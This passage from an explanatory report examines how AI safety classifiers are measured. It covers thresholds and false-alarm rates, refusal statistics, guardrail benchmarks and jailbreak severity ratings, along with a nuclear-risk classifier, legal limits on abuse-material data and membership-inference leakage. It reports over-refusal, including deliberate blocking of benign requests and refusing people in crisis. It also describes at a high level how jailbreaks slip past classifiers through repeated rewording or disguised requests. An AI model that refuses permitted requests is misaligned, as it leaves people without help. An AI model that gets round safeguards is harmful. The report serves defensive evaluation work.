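A second automated check would reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose it passes on 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. The reviewers then receive about 8.6 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones, so 46% of what they read is harmful. The second check would also wrongly dismiss roughly one harmful conversation per million. This calculation assumes that the two checks don't make the same mistakes, which is doubtful if both were trained on the same data.

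Reviewing flagged conversations doesn't show what the classifier missed. Unflagged traffic contains an average of one harmful conversation per two million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. Developers therefore have to estimate the detection rate from attacks they collect or generate, but they can estimate the false-positive rate from real traffic.

### Setting the threshold

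Developers usually set the threshold according to the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the developer has 100,000 harmless conversations. The developer scores them all with the classifier and places the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores, so that exactly 100 conversations are above it. The developer then runs the classifier on a set of attacks and counts how many score above the same threshold.

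The sample of harmless conversations has to be large. If the classifier flags 100 out of 100,000, random variation is about 20% in either direction, so the true rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. With only 1,000 conversations, a threshold set to flag at most 0.1% of them would depend on a single conversation, and the true rate could easily be several times higher than that limit.

Setting every classifier to the same false-positive rate also makes comparisons fair. Otherwise, a classifier can appear better at catching attacks just because it flags more of everything. This is why Cunningham and colleagues set both systems in their first comparison to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

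For the cascade, they applied the 0.1% limit to the second-stage classifier as if it were used alone. The cascade blocks an exchange only if the second stage also flags it, so adding a first stage can't push the blocking rate on WildChat above the limit. They could therefore choose the first-stage threshold from red-team examples, with much less concern about false alarms.

A limit on WildChat doesn't guarantee the same rate elsewhere. A company with many biologists among its customers would probably get more false alarms.

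Developers may also block some harmless requests on purpose. In a July 2026 post on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Its classifiers aim to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some benign requests. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

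This makes a single false-positive rate ambiguous. If the classifier blocks a request to scan public systems, the administrator who made it would call that a false alarm, but the company expected to block many such requests. Reporting a separate block rate for each of the four groups would avoid the argument over which blocks count as errors.

### Anthropic's three refusal figures

Anthropic's early classifiers refused almost half of all traffic, while later ones flagged only a tiny fraction. The three figures usually cited to show this progress measure different things.

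| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype in the 2024 bounty programme | About 44% | Share of Claude traffic refused |
| Improved chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals after adding the classifiers |
| Production CBRN system, 2026 | 0.05% | Share of live traffic flagged, without blocking any of it |

Sharma and colleagues put robustness first when they built the prototype, so its 44% is a poor starting point for measuring progress.

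The 0.38 figure is the difference between two refusal rates, in percentage points. If the model refused 2% of requests without the classifiers, adding them would raise the rate to 2.38%. The figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it corresponds to only 19 extra refusals. With a count that small, the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic but block nothing. They compare it directly with the earlier 0.38, which they describe as a refusal rate but which is a difference in refusals. The 0.05% is a flag rate, so unlike that difference, it also counts exchanges that the guarded model would have refused anyway. A shadow deployment also can't measure how people react to a block. Someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it three times and get three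 more refusals.

The improvement was probably still large. The newer figure, 0.05%, is well below the bottom of the plausible range for the older system, even though it counts exchanges that the model would have refused anyway, which makes it look worse. Covering all CBRN weapons instead of chemical weapons alone most likely makes it look worse too. But dividing one figure by the other to claim a nearly eightfold improvement would be too precise.

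When harm is very rare, the share of traffic a classifier flags is close to its false-positive rate. If 10 conversations in a million are harmful, correct flags make up only about 0.001% of traffic, so the developer can estimate false alarms without labelling any of it. This doesn't work for more common harms. If 400 prompts in a million concern self-harm and the classifier catches 95% of them, correct flags alone make up 0.038% of traffic.

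### What the public benchmarks measure

Operators who buy or download a classifier often rely on public comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares specialist safety classifiers, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models prompted to classify text. Every classifier labelled the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from the WildGuardMix test set and 450 from XSTest. A classifier's main score is the average of its F1 scores on the three datasets.

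Artificial Analysis describes its comparison as independent, but carried it out in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers compared. The makers of the other classifiers had no equivalent role. Artificial Analysis publishes the prompts it used for each classifier, so others can check the set-up.

The average gives all three datasets equal weight, so each XSTest prompt counts roughly 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. The share of harmful prompts also differs, at 44% in XSTest and about 7% in ToxicChat. A classifier that caught 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones on both datasets would have an F1 of 92 on XSTest and 70 on ToxicChat, only because the share of harmful prompts differs.

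Classifiers that take a policy at run time are harder to compare. Artificial Analysis wrote a differently worded policy for each kind. The criterion for IBM's Granite Guardian lists jailbreak attempts as a reason to flag a prompt, but the policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't, so part of any difference between the two classifiers' results may come from the policies.

One of the classifiers is WildGuard, whose training data comes from the same project as the WildGuardMix test set. This gives it an advantage similar to that of a classifier tested on a random split of its own dataset. The comparison also covers only single prompts, without responses or earlier messages, so an operator can't use it to tell whether conversation-level training data worked. Artificial Analysis lists testing on multi-turn conversations as a priority for future benchmarks.

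It also reports recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) separately from specificity (the share of harmless prompts allowed). This is more useful than the average F1 because operators differ in how they weigh missed harmful prompts against blocked harmless ones. A children's service might choose high recall, while a creative-writing tool might prefer a classifier that rarely blocks harmless prompts.

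The comparison includes XSTest to measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that contain words people associate with dangerous requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It is good at exposing a classifier that reacts to single words. But one false alarm among 250 prompts is a rate of 0.4%, so XSTest can't show whether a classifier meets a limit of 0.05%. A developer would need about 6,000 harmless examples with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the classifier meets that limit.

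OR-Bench, a test from 2024, is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that language models generated to sound harmful. Its size allows finer comparisons between topics, but mislabelled prompts can inflate an accurate classifier's measured false-positive rate. If 1% of the prompts labelled harmless were harmful, a perfect classifier would appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. Both tests also consist of deliberately difficult prompts, so a classifier's false-positive rate on them should be much higher than on ordinary traffic.

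Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless one, and gives models separate scores for risk and over-refusal. The same design would work for testing classifiers. If a classifier earned a point only for getting both prompts in a pair right, one that flagged everything would score zero, even though it would classify half the prompts correctly.

Fixed lists of prompts can't measure what happens when somebody keeps trying to get past a safeguard. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The tracker tests AI models rather than stand-alone classifiers, but repeated attempts could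 also get past a classifier, because each new wording is another chance to score below the threshold.

### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for building safety evaluations. They are mainly about testing the model that a classifier guards, but most also apply to classifiers.

Anthropic argues that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well while failing people who need support. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as saying that with a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A classifier test has the same problem if it counts every flag on a self-harm message as a success, including flags that cut off someone who needs help. So the operator has to test the classifier together with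 what happens after a flag.

The company also recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals together, and testing whole conversations. In its example, described by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. One model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can differ each time. The whole conversation counts as a failure if any response is inappropriate.

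Failing a whole conversation for one inappropriate response is sensible for serious harm, but it makes scores depend on conversation length. If each response had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, about 5% of five-turn conversations would fail, compared with about 18% of 20-turn conversations. Results are comparable only if the conversations are about equally long.

A classifier test also has to record when in the conversation the classifier raised its flag. If it flags a romance scam only after the model has written the first message to a widow, the user can already send that message.

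Language models often grade these tests, and Anthropic recommends checking these graders against human experts. A model may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if the rest is harmful. This mistake is particularly damaging in classifier tests because the classifier may make it too, and the test would then record the classifier's misses as correct decisions.

Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which measure how a system behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a particular change caused a difference. The tests described so far in this section are observational. To find out whether new training data improved a classifier, a developer has to train two versions that differ only in that data and compare them on the same withheld examples at the same false-positive rate. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a gain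 of one or two points between single runs could be chance. Anthropic also asks developers to report statistical uncertainty, which would make such small gains easier to judge.

### How serious is a miss?

An attack success rate counts every successful attack equally. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 of 1,000 cyberattack requests, so both have an attack success rate of 1%. One lets through 10 requests for things that any free tool can do. The other lets through nine requests like that, along with a technique that gives a beginner the model's full ability to break into computers.

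Attacks that get past a classifier in similar ways can differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that disguised both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, dropped from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker would get past the safeguards but end up with a less capable model.

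Developers and outside researchers often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, reports that AI companies listen to his organisation's findings but dispute how severe they are and decide for themselves when to fix them. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a shared framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The framework scores jailbreaks on four factors, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

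| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
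| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it sets a minimum and a maximum for the rating. Anthropic's draft from July uses four similar factors and stops scoring if the capability gain is zero.

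With ratings like these, a developer could report how many of a classifier's misses were critical as well as the total. Cunningham and colleagues already do something similar by counting only attacks that answer more than five of eight questions in enough detail. Under the framework, ratings would also depend on how easily someone else could find and use the attack. The ratings would also change which examples are worth collecting, since ten variants of a critical jailbreak would be more useful for retraining than a thousand trivial jailbreaks.

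The ratings would make comparisons over time harder because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have rated high. The same jailbreak today would get zero for capability gain, since every scanner detects the flaw. A classifier's record could therefore improve without any retraining, so a developer who wants to track progress should also keep the unweighted results.

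Severity ratings don't count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have a perfect record. They also depend on judgement, and the companies whose products would be rated belong to the body that wrote the rules. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. It would be useful to have independent raters score the same jailbreaks as part of that work, because the framework can settle disputes about severity only if their scores are similar.

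## How are datasets built and shared when their content is secret, illegal or private?

Some of the most useful training data is text or images that a developer can't lawfully hold or shouldn't publish. It may contain government secrets, illegal material, or a person's private account of a mental breakdown. Developers have found ways to work within these limits, but most of these methods make the classifier harder for outsiders to check.

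### A nuclear classifier built without the secrets

A private company can't write a complete labelling policy for nuclear weapons, because some of the facts that make an answer dangerous are secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US nuclear stockpile. Agency staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The two then developed a classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

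The NNSA used what its red teamers had learned to write a list of risk indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

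Synthetic prompts protected both sides. The agency didn't have to reveal classified information, and the company didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

The indicators work as a labelling policy that omits the secret reasons behind it. That is probably enough for most cases, because recognising that someone wants to build a weapon takes less secret knowledge than judging whether the answer would work. But if a question looks innocent to everyone except a weapons designer, the agency may be unable to list it without revealing why it matters.

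### What the test figures show

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't state how many prompts were benign, but the other figures imply it. With no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt, so:

share of errors = share of harmful prompts × share of those missed

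0.038 = h × 0.052

This gives h = 0.73, so about 27% of the prompts were benign, or some 80 out of roughly 300.

Classifying all 80 benign prompts correctly is weak evidence of a very low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 3.7%, the chance of no errors in 80 prompts would be 0.963^80, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3.7%, or as many as 3,700 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The test was far too small to support Anthropic's interpretation that the classifier would not flag legitimate education, medicine or research.

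The scores may also be too high because Anthropic revised the classifier between rounds. If Anthropic reused prompts from earlier rounds, the final scores partly measure how well it had fixed known mistakes.

Anthropic then deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude traffic, where it raised the false alarms about Middle East news mentioned earlier. The company corrected these by reviewing flagged conversations together, which it calls hierarchical summarisation. One question about a country's weapons programme may look suspicious, but several similar questions in the same week suggest that people are following the news.

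This correction came after the classifier's flag. That works well when a flag only leads to further review, but it would be too late for users whose conversations the classifier had already blocked.

The deployment also produced a small blind test, in which Anthropic's own red teamers, unaware of the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts were involved, and prompts written to be concerning are probably among the easiest to detect. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-positive rate on live traffic.

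### Is there anything to protect?

Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and "security theater", according to the institute. She argues that a language model is limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is unnecessary.

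Her argument works if secrets are the only dangerous thing a model could provide. Anthropic points out that the same physics underlies reactors and weapons, so a model trained only on public material might still help by explaining or combining that material, or by correcting a user's mistakes. The NNSA's red teaming presumably produced some evidence on whether such help would add much to what a good library offers, but the results aren't public.

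Even if a model contains no dangerous information, a classifier could alert the model's operator to someone who is trying to build a weapon. That is surveillance of users rather than protection of secrets, and it needs its own justification.

Khlaaf is right that the published evidence doesn't show that the classifier has prevented any harm. The agency could partly answer her without disclosing anything sensitive, by stating whether an unguarded Claude model gave its testers more help than open literature does.

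Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. This could help them build similar classifiers, but if every company worked from the same list of indicators, their classifiers could all miss the same cases.

### Child sexual abuse material

Synthetic data doesn't solve the problem for images of child sexual abuse, because the synthetic images are illegal too. In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making and distributing indecent photographs of children, and a 1988 law bans possessing them. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the 1978 Act in 1994 to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A developer who used AI to generate such images for a training set would therefore be committing a crime. A 2009 law also covers certain drawings and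 other non-photographic images.

Text is less restricted but still carries risk. Since 2015, it has been an offence in the UK to possess an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Anthropic had a helpful-only model write harmful answers about chemical weapons as training examples. A developer who did the same for child sexual abuse might break that law.

Known images can often be detected without training data. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of material that investigators have already identified. *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, from the Society for Computers & Law, describes how a service can then block a match without anyone having to view it. The UK police database of child sexual abuse material holds millions of files, and border officers can scan a phone for them in about 15 seconds,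 though the scan finds only material already in the database.

New images require a classifier. A developer can obtain one from a specialist organisation, as OpenAI does from Thorn, so that its own staff never handle the material. The developer can also combine a detector for adult sexual content with one that estimates age, both trained on lawful images. But the images this combination has to catch differ from everything either detector was trained on, and the developer can't lawfully collect a test set to measure how many it misses.

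A developer can train a text classifier on prompts and refusals, so nobody has to write a harmful answer. This is enough for an input classifier, but an output classifier would have no harmful answers to learn from and would have to rely on examples from related categories, such as adult sexual content.

Demand for these classifiers is likely to grow. In November 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom finalised rules that require large platforms to detect unfingerprinted abuse material in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

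### Permission to test

The same laws make it hard to check whether an AI model's safeguards work. A tester who asks an image model for abuse material will have made an illegal image if the safeguard fails. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law prevents companies from running such tests or exposes them to serious legal risk if they do, so they can't tell when their safeguards fail.

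In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The proposal lets a minister create a legal defence for people the government authorises. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it, withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

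The government also planned to set up a group of AI and child safety experts to oversee the work. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) lists the group's tasks as protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting the researchers' wellbeing.

The proposal became law on 29 April 2026, but only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that the final Act includes the testing defence. The defence doesn't protect anyone until the minister has made the regulations and authorised a tester.

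The defence will matter more once another part of the Act takes effect. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence wasn't among the provisions that began in June. The government says the law is aimed at offenders and won't criminalise AI developers, but a red team that deliberately tuned a model to produce such images would be wise to get authorisation first.

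The memorandum also defines testing narrowly, as investigating whether a technology can create prohibited material or whether somebody has adapted it to do so. This definition should let an authorised developer measure how often a safeguard fails, but it doesn't clearly allow the developer to keep the resulting images and train a classifier on them.

### Releasing a dataset of attacks

A developer who can legally hold a dataset still has to decide who else can have it. Scale explained its choices about sharing Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, its 2024 set of human-written attack conversations.

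Li and colleagues removed the models' answers and sensitive material, then had lawyers check the rest against US export rules for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses. They told the developers of the tested defences about their findings before publication. Researchers can apply for the prompts through Hugging Face, under a licence that excludes commercial use.

Without the answers, other researchers can't check whether the attacks that the team counted as successful really obtained harmful content, so they have to take the success rate of over 70% largely on trust. The licence also bars the companies most likely to deploy a classifier publicly from using the dataset, unless they negotiate separate terms.

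Gated access discourages casual misuse and leaves a record of who requested the data. It can't stop an approved applicant from passing on a copy, so it is probably best to assume a gated dataset will eventually leak.

Li and colleagues argue that publishing the prompts adds little risk because many other collections of hand-written jailbreaks are already in circulation. This is in some tension with their main finding, since if these attacks worked far better than the automated ones researchers had been using, the dataset is presumably useful to attackers as well as defenders. The argument could also justify each new release by pointing to earlier ones, even if their combined effect was large. But specific jailbreak prompts tend to become less useful as developers retrain their models, whereas a correct answer about a weapon stays dangerous, so it was sensible to remove the answers and keep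 the prompts.

The table compares some ways of releasing a safety dataset.

| What outsiders get | What they can check | Main risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and labels | Almost everything, including individual labels | Harmful answers and attack techniques spread |
| Prompts only, on application | Variety of attacks and overlap with other datasets | Attack techniques spread if someone leaks them |
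| Labelling policy and summary figures | Whether the rules and proportions are sensible | Small, unless the policy itself is sensitive |
| Scores on a hidden test set | How well their own classifier performs | Small, if the number of attempts is limited |

For harassment or ordinary fraud, releasing the full dataset usually seems right. The examples teach criminals little, and earlier sections described several labelling errors that outsiders found only because the data was public. For biological or nuclear weapons, one harmful answer could do more damage than years of better replication would prevent. In these cases, a developer could publish the policy and give the data only to a few outside experts, who would check a random sample of labels. Readers would have to trust the experts, but that is better than relying on the developer's word alone.

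Publishing a training set may also weaken the classifier, because people can guess from gaps in the examples which requests it will miss. A developer can reduce this risk by retraining the classifier on new data before publishing the old data.

### Consent and retention

Real conversations are most valuable for harms that are hard to imitate, such as a mental health crisis, but these are also the conversations people most want to keep private. Hughes and colleagues argue that detecting a crisis requires authentic examples from vulnerable people, which carry a high risk of revealing who those people are.

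Agreeing to use a chatbot is different from agreeing to have your conversations used as training data. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but their consent doesn't cover the other people they mention. In the invented example, the fraudster's neighbour Ruth never agreed to anything, though her name, age and bank may appear in the log. A user's own consent can also be doubtful, because someone who opens a chatbot in despair can't be expected to read a data policy. A developer could ask such users again a week later and leave out anyone who doesn't reply, but those who reply won't be representative of the whole group.

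Anthropic used contractors' queries for its chemical-weapons classifiers and synthetic prompts for the nuclear test. This protects users' privacy but makes the data somewhat less realistic, as the false alarms on conversations about the Middle East showed.

Deleting conversations quickly limits the damage from a breach, but keeping them lets the developer correct a label when the policy changes or investigate a user's complaint about a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to keep the label, policy version and dates for longer than the conversation, although the developer can't relabel a conversation after deleting it.

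If a user withdraws consent after a classifier has been trained on their conversation, the developer can delete the conversation from the dataset, but this doesn't change the trained classifier or remove copies that other researchers may have. The developer should therefore record which classifier versions used each conversation and leave deleted conversations out of future training.

### What a trained classifier can reveal

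A classifier can leak information about its training data even if the developer never releases the data. Suppose an abusive partner has a copy of a woman's messages to a support chatbot. If membership inference confirmed that a distress classifier was trained on them with the label "at risk", the partner would know that she had sent them and how the company had judged her.

The attack relies on classifiers often being more confident about texts they were trained on than about similar new ones. Hughes and colleagues expected this difference to be largest for ambiguous texts. Any well-trained classifier will be confident about an obvious threat, but confidence about a borderline message may mean that the classifier has memorised its label.

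They tested the idea on four language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned as classifiers for single prompts, conversations, users' histories and a mixture of all three. For each test they trained two classifiers on separate halves of similar data, so texts from one half were in the first classifier's training set and texts from the other half were not. Another classifier, trained on neither half, selected the ambiguous texts.

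The next table shows how much the area under the ROC curve rose when the attack concentrated on ambiguous texts. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters.

| Training method | Texts labelled "safe" | Texts labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +0.12 to +0.16 | +0.04 to +0.08 |
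| Full fine-tuning | +0.02 to +0.13 | +0.08 to +0.18 |

With LoRA, the standard attack found little sign of the unsafe texts, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the texts were well protected. The new attack scored above 0.75 on users' histories labelled unsafe, which included emotional-support and therapy conversations.

Leakage also varied by type of harm. In the BeaverTails data, it was strongest for "controversial topics", at 0.66 to 0.73, and reached 0.74 for hate speech on one model. Scores for financial crime and drug abuse were closer to chance. Annotators disagree more about controversial topics and hate, so a classifier may have to memorise more of those labels. Clearer labelling rules might then improve privacy as well as accuracy, though the study didn't test this.

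The attack identified 19% of the conversations labelled as showing distress, at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was 3.5 times as many as the best existing method, which must therefore have found about 5.4%, barely better than the 5% expected from random guessing.

The attack considers only the most ambiguous texts, so the 19% probably describes those and not every distressed user in the data. The attacker also needs to have the conversation already, since the method confirms that a text was used but doesn't reconstruct it. If someone checked 1,000 conversations, of which 10 were in the training set, the attack would correctly pick out about two and wrongly pick out about 50, so only 4% of the conversations it picked out would be right. The attack is much more worrying when the attacker has a good reason to suspect that one particular person is in the data.

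Hughes and colleagues also assume that the attacker receives the classifier's exact scores, but many services reveal only whether they blocked a message. Withholding scores is an easy precaution but not a complete defence, because other researchers have described attacks that need only the final decision.

The team looked for a way to remove vulnerable texts before training. They found no significant evidence that these texts differ from others in the models' internal representations, so filtering by content is unlikely to work.

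Adding random noise to the classifier's logits worked better. Small amounts lowered the attack's score by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced accuracy by less than 1 point. A larger amount lowered the attack's score from 0.87 to 0.70 on the smallest model, which is still well above guessing. The change in accuracy may understate the harm to a classifier that has to keep false positives below 0.1%, because noise can push harmless texts over the threshold. The developer should measure the false-positive rate with the noise on, and reuse the same noise for the same text so that nobody can remove it by averaging the results of repeated queries.

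How a developer makes up for scarce examples also affects privacy. Duplicating the training texts raised the attack's average score on ambiguous texts by 0.11 with two copies and 0.14 with four, and the score reached 0.955 in the worst case. Paraphrasing the texts instead lowered the score by 0.08 and 0.10, and still made the classifier more accurate. A developer with only a few hundred real conversations about distress should therefore paraphrase them rather than repeat them, and have someone check that the same label still fits each paraphrase.
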